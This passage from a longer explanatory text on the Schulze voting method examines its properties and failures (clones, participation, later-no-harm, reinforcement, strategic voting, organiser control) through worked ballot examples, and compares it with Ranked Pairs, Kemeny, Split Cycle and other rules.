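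Truncated ballots break up clones even more easily. Under bottom completion, a voter who lists only x ranks x above d but y equal to d, so x and y are no longer clones. When a party runs several similar candidates, supporters who list only their favourite give up some of the protection that independence of clones provides.

### Which of the clones wins

Independence of clones guarantees that some clone wins when the original candidate would have won, but it does not determine which one. Composition consistency does, by requiring the same result as a two-stage election. In the first stage, each set of clones counts as one candidate. In the second, the rule chooses among the members of the winning set, using only the voters' rankings of those members. Berker and colleagues prove that every rule with this property is independent of clones, but that the converse is false.

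The basic Schulze method fails the stronger test. Their counterexample has 15 ballots: six bcad, five dcba, two adbc and two adcb. Every voter ranks b and c next to each other, so b and c are clones. The majorities are:

| Majority | Votes |
|---|---|
| b over a, and c over a | 11 to 4 |
| a over d | 10 to 5 |
| d over b, and d over c | 9 to 6 |
| b over c | 8 to 7 |

In a two-stage election, the pair of clones, b and c, beats a by 11 to 4, a beats d by 10 to 5, and d beats the pair by 9 to 6. The last majority is the weakest, so the pair wins the first stage. In the second stage, b beats c by 8 to 7, so b should be the only winner.

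The basic method leaves b and c tied instead. The direct link from b to c has strength 8, but the path from b through a and d to c has strength 9. The path from c through a and d to b also has strength 9. Because candidates outside the clone set have identical results against both clones, a path through them is always equally strong in both directions. Here that path is stronger than the direct link, so the 8 to 7 majority for b over c has no effect. If the organisation then drew lots, c would have an even chance of winning although most voters prefer b.

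Schulze repairs this within the tie-breaking procedure. If both detours share a weakest link, he forbids that link, as he does for any other unranked pair. If the weakest links enter or leave the set of clones, he first applies the method to the clones alone and uses the result to order these links. In the example, the links from d to b and from d to c are equally strong. Among the clones alone, b ranks above c, so the procedure treats the link from d to c as slightly stronger. The path from b to c is now stronger than the path from c to b, and b wins. The repair reorders only links of equal strength, so it never overturns a comparison that the basic method had decided.

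One could also run the two stages literally, using an efficient algorithm from Berker and colleagues that works with any rule that treats all candidates alike. The algorithm preserves the Condorcet and Smith criteria but not always monotonicity, because moving one candidate up on one ballot can break up a set of clones and so change the first stage.

### Overruling no stronger majority than necessary

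Any ranking must contradict at least one link in every cycle. Prudence, a criterion that Köhler proposed in 1978, requires the strongest contradicted link to be as weak as possible. Each cycle has a weakest link, and the limit is the strength of the strongest of these. Every ranking contradicts a link at least that strong, and a prudent rule must respect every link stronger than the limit.

On the 21 ballots, the cycle with the strongest weakest link runs from a to c to b and back to a, with 14, 15 and 13 supporters, so the limit is 13. A prudent ranking must respect the three stronger majorities, which are d over b (19), c over b (15) and a over c (14). It therefore places a above c, and both c and d above b. Either a or d could win under such a ranking, but not b or c.

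The Schulze method is prudent. If its ranking does not put a above b, the strongest path from b to a is at least as strong as the link from a to b. The path and the link form a cycle in which no link is weaker than the one from a to b, so that link is no stronger than the limit.

Prudence does not explain why d wins and a does not. Schulze explains this by applying the idea behind Minimax to groups as well as single candidates. For each group smaller than the whole field, we find the strongest link entering it from outside. The groups for which this link is weakest make up what he calls the MinMax set, and the Schulze winner always comes from it. On the 21 ballots, the lowest value is 12, which belongs to d alone, so d wins.

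The 15 ballots with three clones show why the groups matter. The strongest link to d alone has 9 supporters, and the strongest link to each single clone has 10. But the strongest link from outside into the group of x, y and z has only 6, because the only outsider is d. Minimax compares single candidates and elects d, while the MinMax set consists of the three clones. Such cases are uncommon. In simulations by Wright that Schulze cites, the two rules agreed almost 99% of the time.

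### Reversing every ballot

The mathematician Donald Saari proposed the reversal symmetry criterion in 1994. It requires the collective ranking to reverse if every voter reverses the ranking on their ballot. The set of winners must also change, unless all the candidates are tied.

Under the Schulze method, reversing every ballot reverses the final ranking. The link from b to a gets the support and opposition that the link from a to b had, so each path becomes an equally strong path in the opposite direction. The strengths of the strongest paths from a to b and from b to a therefore swap, which reverses the order of a and b. For the 21 ballots, the ranking d, a, c, b becomes b, c, a, d.

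Minimax fails the test on the 15 ballots with three clones. It elects d, and when we reverse the ballots it elects d again, because d is now the Condorcet winner, beating each clone by 9 to 6. If we used the reversed ballots to find the worst candidate, minimax would pick d as both best and worst. The Schulze method puts d last on the original ballots and first on the reversed ones.

When there are ties, reversal symmetry also prevents a rule from always electing the only undefeated candidate alone. Suppose a ties with b, c and d, who form a cycle among themselves. Then a is the only undefeated candidate, both before and after the ballots are reversed, so such a rule would elect a alone both times. The Schulze method elects a together with at least one candidate from the cycle. In general, it elects every undefeated candidate, and a candidate with a defeat can join them only by tying with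 all of them one to one.

### When the best or worst candidate leaves

Organisations sometimes have to remove a candidate after the vote, for example when the winner declines the post. In 2023 Munger objected that the Schulze method could then put the runner-up in last place. Schulze proves that this cannot happen if the original race had at least three candidates.

Suppose that a is the sole winner, that only a ranks above b, and that b would rank below everyone else if a left. The proof shows that these assumptions contradict one another:

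1. Removing a only removes paths, so no path to b gets stronger. If b falls below everyone, then b's strongest path to every other candidate must have gone through a.
2. These paths must go from b straight to a. If one of them went to another candidate x first, the direct link from b to x would already be a strongest path to x, and it would avoid a.
3. Because a ranks above b, the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the link from b to a. If it went through another candidate x, then x would have a stronger path to b than b has to x, and x would rank above b. But only a does. The path must therefore be the direct link, and a beats b.
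4. All of b's strongest paths now start with a defeat. Take any third candidate c. If b beats or ties with c, the direct link from b to c is stronger than the path through a, which contradicts step 1. If c beats b, then c ranks above b, which contradicts the assumption that only a does.

Reversal symmetry implies that removing the last-placed candidate cannot make the second-last candidate the sole winner either. So removing the best or the worst candidate never completely reverses the ranking of the rest.

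The order can still change a great deal without reversing completely. On the 21 ballots the ranking is d, a, c, b. If d withdraws, the others stay in the order a, c, b. But if b withdraws, d loses its path to a through b. The remaining majorities are a over c with 14 votes, c over d with 12, and d over a with 11. Since d's victory over a is now the weakest, a wins. The new ranking is a, c, d, so the withdrawal of the last-placed candidate moves d from first place to last.

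## What the method does not guarantee

The Schulze method lacks several properties that voters might expect. Most of them are incompatible with Condorcet consistency, so an organisation that wants them has to give up always electing the Condorcet winner.

| Property | What it requires | Possible for a Condorcet-consistent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voting never gives a voter a worse winner than staying at home | No, with at least 4 candidates and 12 voters |
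| Positive involvement | An extra ballot that puts a winner alone in first place never makes that candidate lose | Yes |
| Negative involvement | An extra ballot that puts a loser alone in last place never makes that candidate win | Yes |
| Later-no-harm | Adding lower choices to a ballot never hurts a candidate already on it | No |
| Reinforcement | A candidate who wins alone in each of two districts also wins when the districts vote as one | No |
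| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two candidates depends only on how voters order those two | No |

### Participation

The 21 ballots break participation. Candidate d wins, and the two badc voters rank d third, below a. If those two had stayed at home, a would have won:

| Majority | Without the two badc voters | With them |
|---|---|---|
| d over b | 19 to 0 | 19 to 2 |
| c over b | 15 to 4 | 15 to 6 |
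| a over c | 12 to 7 | 14 to 7 |
| c over d | 12 to 7 | 12 to 9 |
| b over a | 11 to 8 | 13 to 8 |
| d over a | 11 to 8 | 11 to 10 |

On the 19 ballots, the path from a through c to d has strength 12, and no path from d to a is stronger than 11. The two extra voters rank b above a, which raises both b's majority over a and the strength of the path from d through b to a to 13. As a result, d overtakes a. Because the two voters ranked b first, the winner changes from their second choice, a, to their third, d.

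Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule has this fault when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters used a computer search to find a proof that needs only 12 voters and is short enough to follow by hand. The proof starts from ten ballots: two abdc, three bdca, three cabd and two dcab. Suppose some Condorcet-consistent rule always names one winner and satisfies participation. Swapping a with d and b with c gives the same ten ballots, so we can assume the rule elects a or b.

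1. Add two abcd voters. Participation means they cannot end up with c or d, so the winner is still a or b.
2. Suppose it is a. Remove two bdca voters, who rank a last. The winner must still be a, or these voters would have done better to stay away. Add an acdb voter, and again a must still win. But c now beats every rival by 6 to 5, so the rule must elect c. This is a contradiction.
3. The winner after step 1 is therefore b. Remove one dcab voter, who ranks b last, and b still wins. Remove two cabd voters, who rank only d below b, and the winner is b or d.
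4. Suppose it is b. Add two badc voters, and b must still win. But a now beats b and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.
5. Suppose it is d. Remove one abcd voter and add three dcba voters, and d must still win. But b now beats a and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no such rule exists. With more than four candidates, the same proof works if every voter ranks the extra candidates at the bottom.

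With four candidates, twelve is the smallest number of voters for which no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. For up to 11 voters, the computer constructed a rule that does, as a table with 1,204,215 entries. Moulin showed that Minimax satisfies participation with three candidates if a fixed order of the candidates breaks its ties. With three candidates, the Schulze method with margins elects the same candidate as Minimax unless two margins are equal, so it can violate participation only when there are ties.

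Moulin's theorem covers only rules that always name a single winner, and the Schulze method sometimes leaves a tie. But Brandt and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for rules that allow ties, starting at 17 voters if people judge a set of tied winners by its best member and at 14 if they judge it by its worst.

### Positive and negative involvement

Holliday and Pacuit do not think a failure of participation is a serious defect in itself. A badc ballot supports a over d, but it also supports b over a and d over c, and in a cycle those two comparisons can matter more. They are some reason for the winner to change from a to d when the ballot is added.

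They object much more strongly when a rule responds in the wrong way to a voter's first or last place, where the ballot contains no such mixed message. Positive involvement and negative involvement rule this out. The Schulze method fails both, as an example from Schulze with six candidates shows:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | adebcf |
| 3 | bfecda |
| 4 | cabfde |
| 1 | dbcefa |
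| 4 | defabc |
| 2 | ecbdfa |
| 2 | facdbe |

The majorities contain two separate cycles. In one, a beats b, b beats f and f beats a. In the other, d beats e, e beats c and c beats d. Candidate a leads the first cycle and d leads the second, so the winner depends on the majorities between the two cycles. The strongest majority from the first cycle to the second is b over c, with 11 votes to 8. Every majority in the other direction is 10 to 9, so a wins.

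Now two more people vote, both with the ranking aefcbd. They put a first and d last, and d wins:

| Ballots | b over c | e over f | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 19 | 11 to 8 | 10 to 9 | a |
| One more | 11 to 9 | 11 to 9 | a and d tie |
| Two more | 11 to 10 | 12 to 9 | d |

The new voters prefer c to b, which weakens the link from a's group to d's. They also prefer e to f, which strengthens a link in the other direction. The first of the two ballots brings their least favourite candidate into a tie for the win, which violates negative involvement. The second removes their favourite from the tie, which violates positive involvement.

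Positive involvement means that an extra ballot with x first never makes x lose, and negative involvement means that an extra ballot with x last never makes x win. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) proves that a rule using only margins either satisfies both properties or fails both. Suppose x wins, and an extra ballot with x first makes x lose. If another voter then submits the exact reverse of that ballot, the two cancel out and x wins again, even though the second voter ranked x last. Under winning votes, the argument still works for full rankings without ties, but a ballot with ties and its exact reverse do not always cancel out.

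Some Condorcet-consistent rules, including Minimax and Split Cycle, do satisfy both properties, but they give up something that the Schulze method has. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no rule can satisfy all of the following:

- It elects the Condorcet winner alone.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser.
- Any tied winner can become the sole winner through one extra ballot.
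- It satisfies positive involvement.

The Schulze method has the first three properties, so it cannot have the fourth. Minimax lacks the second property, and Split Cycle lacks the third. The theorem still holds if negative involvement replaces positive involvement, if independence of clones replaces the second property, or if any fixed number of extra ballots may be added to break a tie. The proof uses five candidates. With two or three candidates, Minimax has all four properties.

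The Schulze method does satisfy a weaker property, also defined by Holliday, that covers only extra ballots listing a single candidate. A ballot that lists only a helps a in every comparison with another candidate and leaves all other comparisons unchanged, so, as in the proof of monotonicity, it cannot cause a to lose. If the two aefcbd voters had listed only a, a would still have won.

### Later-no-harm

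It was therefore the lower choices of those two voters that defeated their favourite. Later-no-harm requires that this never happen. A simpler failure has 100 voters and three candidates:

| Number of ballots | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 49 | A only |
| 24 | B only |
| 27 | C, then B |

Under bottom completion, B beats A by 51 to 49, A beats C by 49 to 27, and C beats B by 27 to 24. B's majority over A has the smallest margin, so A wins under margins. If the 49 A voters add B as their second choice, B beats C by 73 to 27. B is then the Condorcet winner, and A loses because its own supporters ranked a second candidate.

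Under winning votes, the weakest majority is C over B, with 27 supporters. B wins even before the A voters list B, so listing B does not hurt them. However, winning votes do not guarantee later-no-harm. In the six-candidate example, under either measure, a wins if the two extra voters list only a, but d wins if they submit their full ranking.

No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies later-no-harm, as an example with nine ballots shows. Three voters submit abc, bca and cab. Two more list only a, two only b and two only c. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 3. The three candidates are in identical positions, so we can suppose that a is a winner. If the two voters who listed only a add c as their second choice, c beats b by 5 to 4 and still beats a by 4 to 3. Now c is the Condorcet winner and must win alone, so a loses.

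An organisation that uses the Schulze method therefore cannot truthfully promise voters that ranking more candidates will never hurt their favourite.

### Reinforcement

Suppose an organisation has two districts that vote on the same three candidates:

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 0 |
| bca | 3 | 0 |
| cab | 3 | 2 |
| acb | 0 | 3 |

The pairwise counts are:

| Pair | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
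|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 7 to 3 | 5 to 0 | 12 to 3 |
| b against c | 7 to 3 | 0 to 5 | 7 to 8 |
| c against a | 6 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 7 |
| Winner | a | a | c |

District 1 has a cycle, and its weakest majority is c over a, so a wins there. In District 2, a is the Condorcet winner. When the organisation counts all 15 ballots together, c beats both rivals by 8 to 7 and wins.

District 1 elects a, even though a majority there prefers c to a, because c loses heavily to b. The voters in District 2 all prefer c to b, so that defeat disappears when the two districts' ballots are combined. District 2 also prefers a to c, but too narrowly to reverse c's majority over a. Scoring rules do not have this problem, because a candidate with the highest total in each district also has the highest total overall.

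Under every Condorcet-consistent rule, a candidate can win both districts but lose the combined election. If District 1 instead has two abc, two bca and two cab ballots, the candidates form a balanced cycle, and we can rename them so that the rule elects a there. Then a also wins District 2, but c is the Condorcet winner of the combined election, beating a by 6 to 5 and b by 7 to 4.

Branches can still count their own ballots, since the combined pairwise table is the sum of the branch tables. They should report those tables, not only their winners.

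### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Schulze ranking of two candidates can depend on a third. In the earlier example with 21 ballots, a overtakes d when b withdraws, although no voter has changed their mind about a and d. No Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid this dependence. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, then whoever wins would lose to one of the others if the third withdrew.

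Some of these changes are reasonable. Holliday and Pacuit give an example in which a beats c narrowly. Candidate b then joins, beats a by a larger margin, and loses to c by an even larger one. They think c should now win, because the new majorities are evidence against a. They consider a change of winner a fault only when a majority prefers the old winner to the newcomer but the newcomer's arrival makes somebody else win.

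The Schulze method can have this fault even when the preference is unanimous. In another of Schulze's examples, 13 voters first rank four candidates, and then a fifth, e, joins:

| Number of ballots | Without e | With e |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | acdb | aecdb |
| 2 | bcda | bcdae |
| 4 | bdac | bdaec |
| 2 | cdab | cdabe |

Without e, the winner is a, and b is the Condorcet loser, losing 7 to 6 to each of the others. Adding e makes b the winner, even though every voter ranks e below a and b's only victory is over e. Candidate b beats e by 8 to 5, e beats c by 9 to 4, c beats d by 9 to 4 and d beats a by 8 to 5. This gives b a path to a of strength 8, while the strongest path from a to b is still the direct link with 7 votes.

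Only two ballots keep the protection for clones from applying here. The other 11 voters rank a and e next to each other, but the two cdabe voters put b between them. If those two had voted cdaeb, a and e would have been clones and a would still have won.

### When honest ballots can cause these failures

Leaving aside exact ties, several of these failures can occur only when there is a cycle. Suppose an extra ballot changes the Condorcet winner from x to y. That ballot must rank y above x, because it reversed x's majority over y, so the new voter has no reason to regret voting. A failure of participation or involvement therefore requires a cycle before or after the new ballot. Reinforcement can fail only if at least one district has a cycle, because a candidate who beats every rival in both districts also does so in the combined count.

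Spoilers also require a cycle. If a is the Condorcet winner and e joins, every other candidate still loses to a, so only a or e can be the Condorcet winner. Anyone else can win only if there is a cycle.

Only 0.4% of the American contests in the first section lacked a Condorcet winner, so failures of this kind should be very rare in large public elections. They matter more to a club choosing among many options. But the rarity of cycles offers less protection against strategic voting, because voters can create a cycle by misreporting their preferences.

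### Truncation, burying and compromise

Voters can change the result in their favour by truncating their ballots, by burying a rival below candidates they like less, or by compromising, which means ranking an acceptable candidate above their favourite. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule is open to strategic voting if it always produces a single winner, makes it possible for at least three candidates to win and does not let one voter dictate the result.

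In the 21-ballot election, the eight acdb voters would prefer a to d, and they can elect a if they act together:

| Ballot of the eight voters | d over b | Winner under margins | Winner under winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| acdb (honest) | 19 to 2 | d | d |
| a, c, then nothing | 11 to 2 | d | a |
| acbd (burying d) | 11 to 10 | a | a |

The strongest path from d to a goes through b. If the eight voters rank b above d, they reduce its first link, from d to b, to 11 votes, below the 12 on the path from a to d. This does not weaken any of the links that a needs. All eight have to take part, since with only seven a and d would tie.

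Truncation works here under winning votes but not under margins. When the eight voters drop d and b from their ballots, they remove their support for d over b without adding any opposition, so the number of winning votes falls to 11, but the margin is still 9. An earlier section showed that winning votes protect a Condorcet winner who has an absolute majority over the truncating group's favourite, but that protection doesn't apply here because this election has no Condorcet winner.

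The two badc voters have an easier way to elect a. If they compromise and submit abdc, b's majority over a falls from 13 to 11, and a wins. The four cdba voters would also like to replace d, but they cannot elect c, the only candidate they prefer to d. They already rank c first, and however they rank the other candidates, a path of strength 14 from a to c remains, while no path from c to a can be stronger than 13.

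Strategic votes can also backfire. Suppose the 49 A voters in the 100-ballot election honestly prefer B to C:

| Ballot of the 49 voters | Winner under margins | Winner under winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B (honest) | B | B |
| A only | A | B |
| A, then C (burying B) | A | C |

When the 49 voters bury B, C beats B by 76 to 24, B beats A by 51 to 49, and A beats C by 49 to 27. Under winning votes, the weakest majority is A over C, so C, the candidate those 49 voters like least, wins. Under margins, burying elects A, the same result as truncation.

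Other voters can respond. Under margins, if the 49 A voters list only A, two of the 27 C voters can stop A from winning by ranking B above C. B then beats C by 26 to 25 and becomes the Condorcet winner. But these two voters have to guess what the A voters will do and abandon their favourite.

### How hard it is to find a successful strategy

A rule might still be safe in practice if voters could not work out which false ballots would succeed. For several rules, including the Borda count, the single transferable vote and Minimax, this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem is easier for the Schulze method. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that determines whether a coalition of any size can elect a chosen candidate, and finds the ballots it would need to cast. The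 running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of candidates and voters. David Parkes and Lirong Xia had already solved the case of one voter who wants a candidate to be the only winner.

If the coalition can make a candidate one of the winners, it can do so by having all its members cast the same ballot, with that candidate at the top. The algorithm therefore only has to look for one ballot. It first sets an upper limit on how strong each rival's path to the candidate may become, and lowers these limits until they are consistent with one another. If a limit drops below what the coalition can bring about, no strategy will succeed. Otherwise, the algorithm fills in the rest of the ballot from the top down, placing rivals with higher limits first.

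A similar result holds when some votes count for more than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. If the number of candidates is fixed, the coalition can try every ranking, since it is enough for all its members to cast the same ballot.

Making a candidate the only winner takes exactly one more voter than making it a joint winner. On the 21 ballots, one extra acdb voter lets candidate a share the win with d, and a second makes a the only winner. Organisers can also use the algorithm legitimately during a count, to check whether the remaining ballots could elect anyone else if their voters worked together. If not, they can already declare the winner.

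Gaspers and colleagues call the ease of manipulation a potential shortcoming of the Schulze method, but this is a fairly weak reason to switch to a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate. NP-hardness means that some elections are difficult to manipulate, and these may be large or unusual. With five candidates there are only 120 full rankings, so a coalition can test each one as a shared ballot under any rule that is quick to count. Voters can also bury the strongest rival without calculating anything.

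Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. The algorithm takes all the other ballots as input, while real voters have at best a poll. The eight acdb voters would have to know that d's lead depends on a path through b, and then all agree to rank b, their least favourite candidate, higher. Secret ballots, and keeping partial results private until voting ends, make this harder.

### Control by the organiser

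An organiser can change a result without casting a false ballot, by adding or removing candidates or voters. Researchers call this control. With the 21 ballots, removing candidates gives the organiser nearly as much power as setting the order of votes did in the first section:

| Candidates removed | Winner |
|---|---|
| None | d |
| a | c |
| b | a |
| c | d |
| d | a |
| c and d | b |

An organiser can also control the result by changing who votes. One who wants a to win can disqualify the two badc voters, even though both prefer a to d, or admit two more acdb voters.

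In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) study 44 standard types of control under seven voting rules, including the Schulze method. These types include adding or removing candidates or voters, and splitting either into groups for a preliminary round. Two types count as identical if they succeed in exactly the same elections. Across the seven rules, the researchers found 64 new pairs of identical types and 1,901 new pairs that differ. They also prove that, under any voting rule, a type of control that aims to elect a candidate is never identical to one that aims to stop a candidate. These results save researchers from analysing the same problem twice, but they do not measure how hard each type is to carry out.

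The worst-case difficulty of working out which candidates to admit again offers little protection. With ten candidates, only 512 possible fields include the organiser's favourite, and a computer can run the Schulze count on all of them in moments. Fixing the list of candidates and the electoral roll before anyone votes is a better defence, because the organiser then has to choose whom to admit without seeing the ballots.

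## Other voting rules on the same ballots

The Schulze method elects d on the 21 ballots. Other rules elect a, c or d from the same ballots, and some leave two candidates tied. The results differ partly because the rules count different things. But several rules start from the same six majorities as the Schulze method and still produce different results, because they disregard different majorities to resolve the cycles.

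### Rules that need one number per candidate

| Rule | What it compares | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 | a |
| Bucklin | First and second places | 10 | 6 | 15 | 11 | c |
| Borda | Points | 32 | 21 | 34 | 39 | d |
| Copeland | One-to-one wins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | c and d |
| Minimax | Margin of the worst defeat | 5 | 17 | 7 | 3 | d |

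Plurality counts only each voter's first choice, so it elects candidate a even though 13 of the 21 voters prefer b to a. It is well justified only when voters know their favourite and little else.

*Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares five voting rules, including the Bucklin rule. Under Bucklin, a candidate with a majority of first places wins. If there is none, the rule adds second places, then third, until at least one candidate has a majority, and elects the candidate with the highest total at that point. Here, c and d both reach the required 11 votes when second places are added, and c wins with the higher total.

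The Borda count uses the same pairwise table as the Schulze method, because a ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. Candidate d gets 11 points from the comparison with a, 19 from the one with b and 9 from the one with c, for a total of 39. Nearly half come from the comparison with b, the weakest candidate.

Instant-runoff voting works in rounds, so it doesn't fit the table. It first eliminates b, who has two first places. The two badc ballots pass to a, which makes the totals 10 for a, 4 for c and 7 for d. It then eliminates c. The four cdba ballots pass to d, who beats a by 11 to 10.

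This winner may not be the Condorcet winner, even when there is one. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this with a simplified version of the Burlington election. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive last. Another 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican, and the other 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat would beat the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and the Progressive then wins.

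The Copeland rule elects the candidate with the most one-to-one wins. With four candidates, no Condorcet winner and no tied comparisons, it always produces a tie for first place. The six comparisons produce six wins, and nobody has three because that candidate would be the Condorcet winner, so at least two candidates must have two each.

Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes settling such ties in favour of the candidate with the smallest loss. On the 21 ballots, c lost to a by 7 and d lost to c by 3, so d wins. He also considers a variant that first uses the comparisons among the tied candidates, which would elect c because c beat d. With four candidates, the two versions differ only in a type of election that Holliday calls extremely rare, and the 21 ballots are an example of it.

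He argues that public elections need a method that voters and lawmakers can follow, and this rule can be explained in one sentence as "most wins, then smallest loss". That makes it better suited to public elections than the Schulze method. Simplicity matters less for a club that has software and members willing to learn a more complex rule.

### Ranked Pairs and River

Nicolaus Tideman's Ranked Pairs goes through the majorities from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with majorities already kept. Jobst Heitzig's River does the same but keeps at most one defeat of each candidate.

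| Majority | Votes | Ranked Pairs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 19 to 2 | Keep | Keep |
| c over b | 15 to 6 | Keep | Skip, b already has a defeat |
| a over c | 14 to 7 | Keep | Keep |
| b over a | 13 to 8 | Skip, cycle of a, c and b | Keep |
| c over d | 12 to 9 | Keep | Skip, cycle of d, b, a and c |
| d over a | 11 to 10 | Skip, cycle of a, c and d | Skip, a already has a defeat |

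Ranked Pairs keeps majorities that fit only one ranking (a, c, d, b), so a wins. River keeps d over b, b over a, and a over c. These majorities leave only d undefeated, so d wins.

River produces a winner and a tree of defeats leading down from that winner, which makes it convenient to count by hand. Adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate never changes the River winner, but it can change the Schulze winner. In the 13-ballot example in the previous section, adding e, whom every voter ranked below a, changed the Schulze winner from a to b. River and Ranked Pairs both elect a in that example with or without e, although Ranked Pairs does not guarantee this in general.

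### Why Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method disagree

The Schulze ranking is d, a, c, b. Both rankings put a above b, although 13 voters, a majority, prefer b to a. The two rules differ in how they treat that majority afterwards.

Ranked Pairs skips b over a and never uses it again. This breaks the chain from d through b and a to c, the only chain that could have blocked c over d. When Ranked Pairs reaches c over d, it therefore keeps that majority, which in turn blocks d over a.

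The Schulze method still uses the majority for b over a as a link, even though it ranks a above b. The strongest path from d to a runs through b and has strength 13, while the path from a through c to d has strength 12. Without the link from b to a, the strongest path from d to a would be the direct majority of 11, and a would win under the Schulze method too.

There is something odd about letting an overruled majority decide another comparison. But the 13 voters who prefer b to a have given a real reason against electing a, and that reason does not disappear because the ranking as a whole cannot satisfy them. Which argument matters more depends on what the organisation wants from the count:

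| | Ranked Pairs | Schulze |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | a, c, d, b | d, a, c, b |
| Majorities overruled | b over a (13 to 8), d over a (11 to 10) | b over a (13 to 8), c over d (12 to 9) |
| Defeats of the winner | 13 to 8 and 11 to 10 | 12 to 9 |

The Ranked Pairs result is the better complete ranking because it overrules a one-vote majority, while the Schulze ranking overrules a three-vote majority. If the only question is who gets the job, d is easier to defend than a, because only c beats d, while both b and d beat a. Twelve voters prefer c to d. Thirteen prefer b to a, and 11 of them also prefer d to a.

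Ranked Pairs has a clearer advantage when candidates may drop out after the vote. Holliday and Pacuit cite a characterisation by Thomas Zavist and Tideman that explains why. Whenever a Ranked Pairs ranking puts x above y, there is a chain of majorities from x to y that moves down the ranking at every step, and each link is at least as strong as any majority for y over x. Here a ranks above d because the links in the chain a, c, d have 14 and 12 votes, compared with 11 for d over a. Such a chain passes only through candidates ranked between its two ends. If the top or bottom candidate withdraws, all the chains among the others remain, so their order stays the same.

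The Schulze path from d to a, by contrast, runs through b, who comes last. As shown earlier, when b withdraws, the Schulze order of the others changes from d, a, c to a, c, d. Ranked Pairs orders them a, c, d with or without b.

In *p-Orderings*, Aazami and Bray (2025) list the protection against a last-placed candidate among the attractions of Ranked Pairs. They also note that, when no two margins are equal, each candidate in the ranking has beaten the one directly below. On the 21 ballots, for example, a beat c by 14 to 7, c beat d by 12 to 9 and d beat b by 19 to 2. Ranked Pairs is the better choice for a list of reserves, or for a ranking from which an organisation will fill posts one after another.

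### Kemeny and the cost of a whole ranking

John Kemeny's rule considers every possible ranking, adds up the margins of the majorities that each one contradicts, and chooses the ranking with the lowest total. Patrick Slater's rule only counts the contradicted majorities and ignores their size. With four candidates there are 24 rankings, and three of them matter here:

| Ranking | Contradicted majorities (margins) | Number | Sum | Sum of squares |
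|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, d, b, a | a over c (7) | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| a, c, d, b | b over a (5), d over a (1) | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| d, a, c, b | b over a (5), c over d (3) | 2 | 8 | 34 |

Slater's rule elects c, because one contradiction is enough to break all three cycles. Kemeny elects a, with a total of 6.

Aazami and Bray show that Slater's rule, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs belong to one family. For each ranking, they raise every margin it contradicts to a power p and add up the results. The best ranking has the smallest total. As p approaches zero, every contradiction counts the same, which gives Slater's rule. At p = 1 the rule is Kemeny's. As p grows, the largest contradicted margin outweighs all the smaller ones together. If no margin is zero and no two are equal, Ranked Pairs finds the best ranking for every sufficiently large p.

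On the 21 ballots, c wins for p below about 0.76, a wins for every higher value, and d never wins. A ranking with d first contradicts the majority for c over d, which adds a penalty of 3^p, and must also break the cycle of a, c and b, which adds at least 5^p. The ranking a, c, d, b has a total penalty of only 5^p + 1. So the Schulze method elects d by comparing candidates through paths, which no rule in this family does, rather than by weighting the contradicted majorities differently.

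The case for Kemeny's rule is strongest when voters are trying to find a correct order, as when judges assess grant applications. If there is a true ranking, and each judge orders each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the other pairs, then the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one. The rule is also consistent across panels. If two panels have the same Kemeny ranking, so does the combined panel, because the ranking that minimizes disagreement with each panel's ballots also minimizes the total disagreement.

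It is a poor choice where people can nominate freely, because it lacks independence of clones. Suppose two copies of d join the 21-ballot election, and every voter ranks them directly below d. The ranking with a first now contradicts the majority for b over a and three majorities for the versions of d over a, each by a margin of 1, so its cost rises to 8. The ranking with c first still has a cost of 7, so c replaces a as the winner, although neither was copied.

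### Why Split Cycle keeps both a and d

Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle marks the majority with the smallest margin in each cycle among the original majorities. After checking every cycle, it discards all the marked majorities. The candidates with no remaining defeats win.

| Cycle | Margins | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| a over c, c over b, b over a | 7, 9, 5 | b over a |
| a over c, c over d, d over a | 7, 3, 1 | d over a |
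| a over c, c over d, d over b, b over a | 7, 3, 17, 5 | c over d |

The remaining majorities are d over b, c over b and a over c, which leave a and d undefeated. Ranked Pairs elects one of these two candidates and the Schulze method elects the other.

Ranked Pairs keeps c over d because it has already skipped b over a. Split Cycle does not process the pairs in sequence, so it still discards c over d because of the long cycle.

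Under Split Cycle, x defeats y only if x's direct majority over y is stronger than every path back from y to x. The direct majority for d over a has 11 votes, and the path back from a to d has strength 12, so d does not defeat a. The Schulze method replaces the direct majority with the strongest path from d to a, which has strength 13. This exceeds 12, so the Schulze method excludes a.

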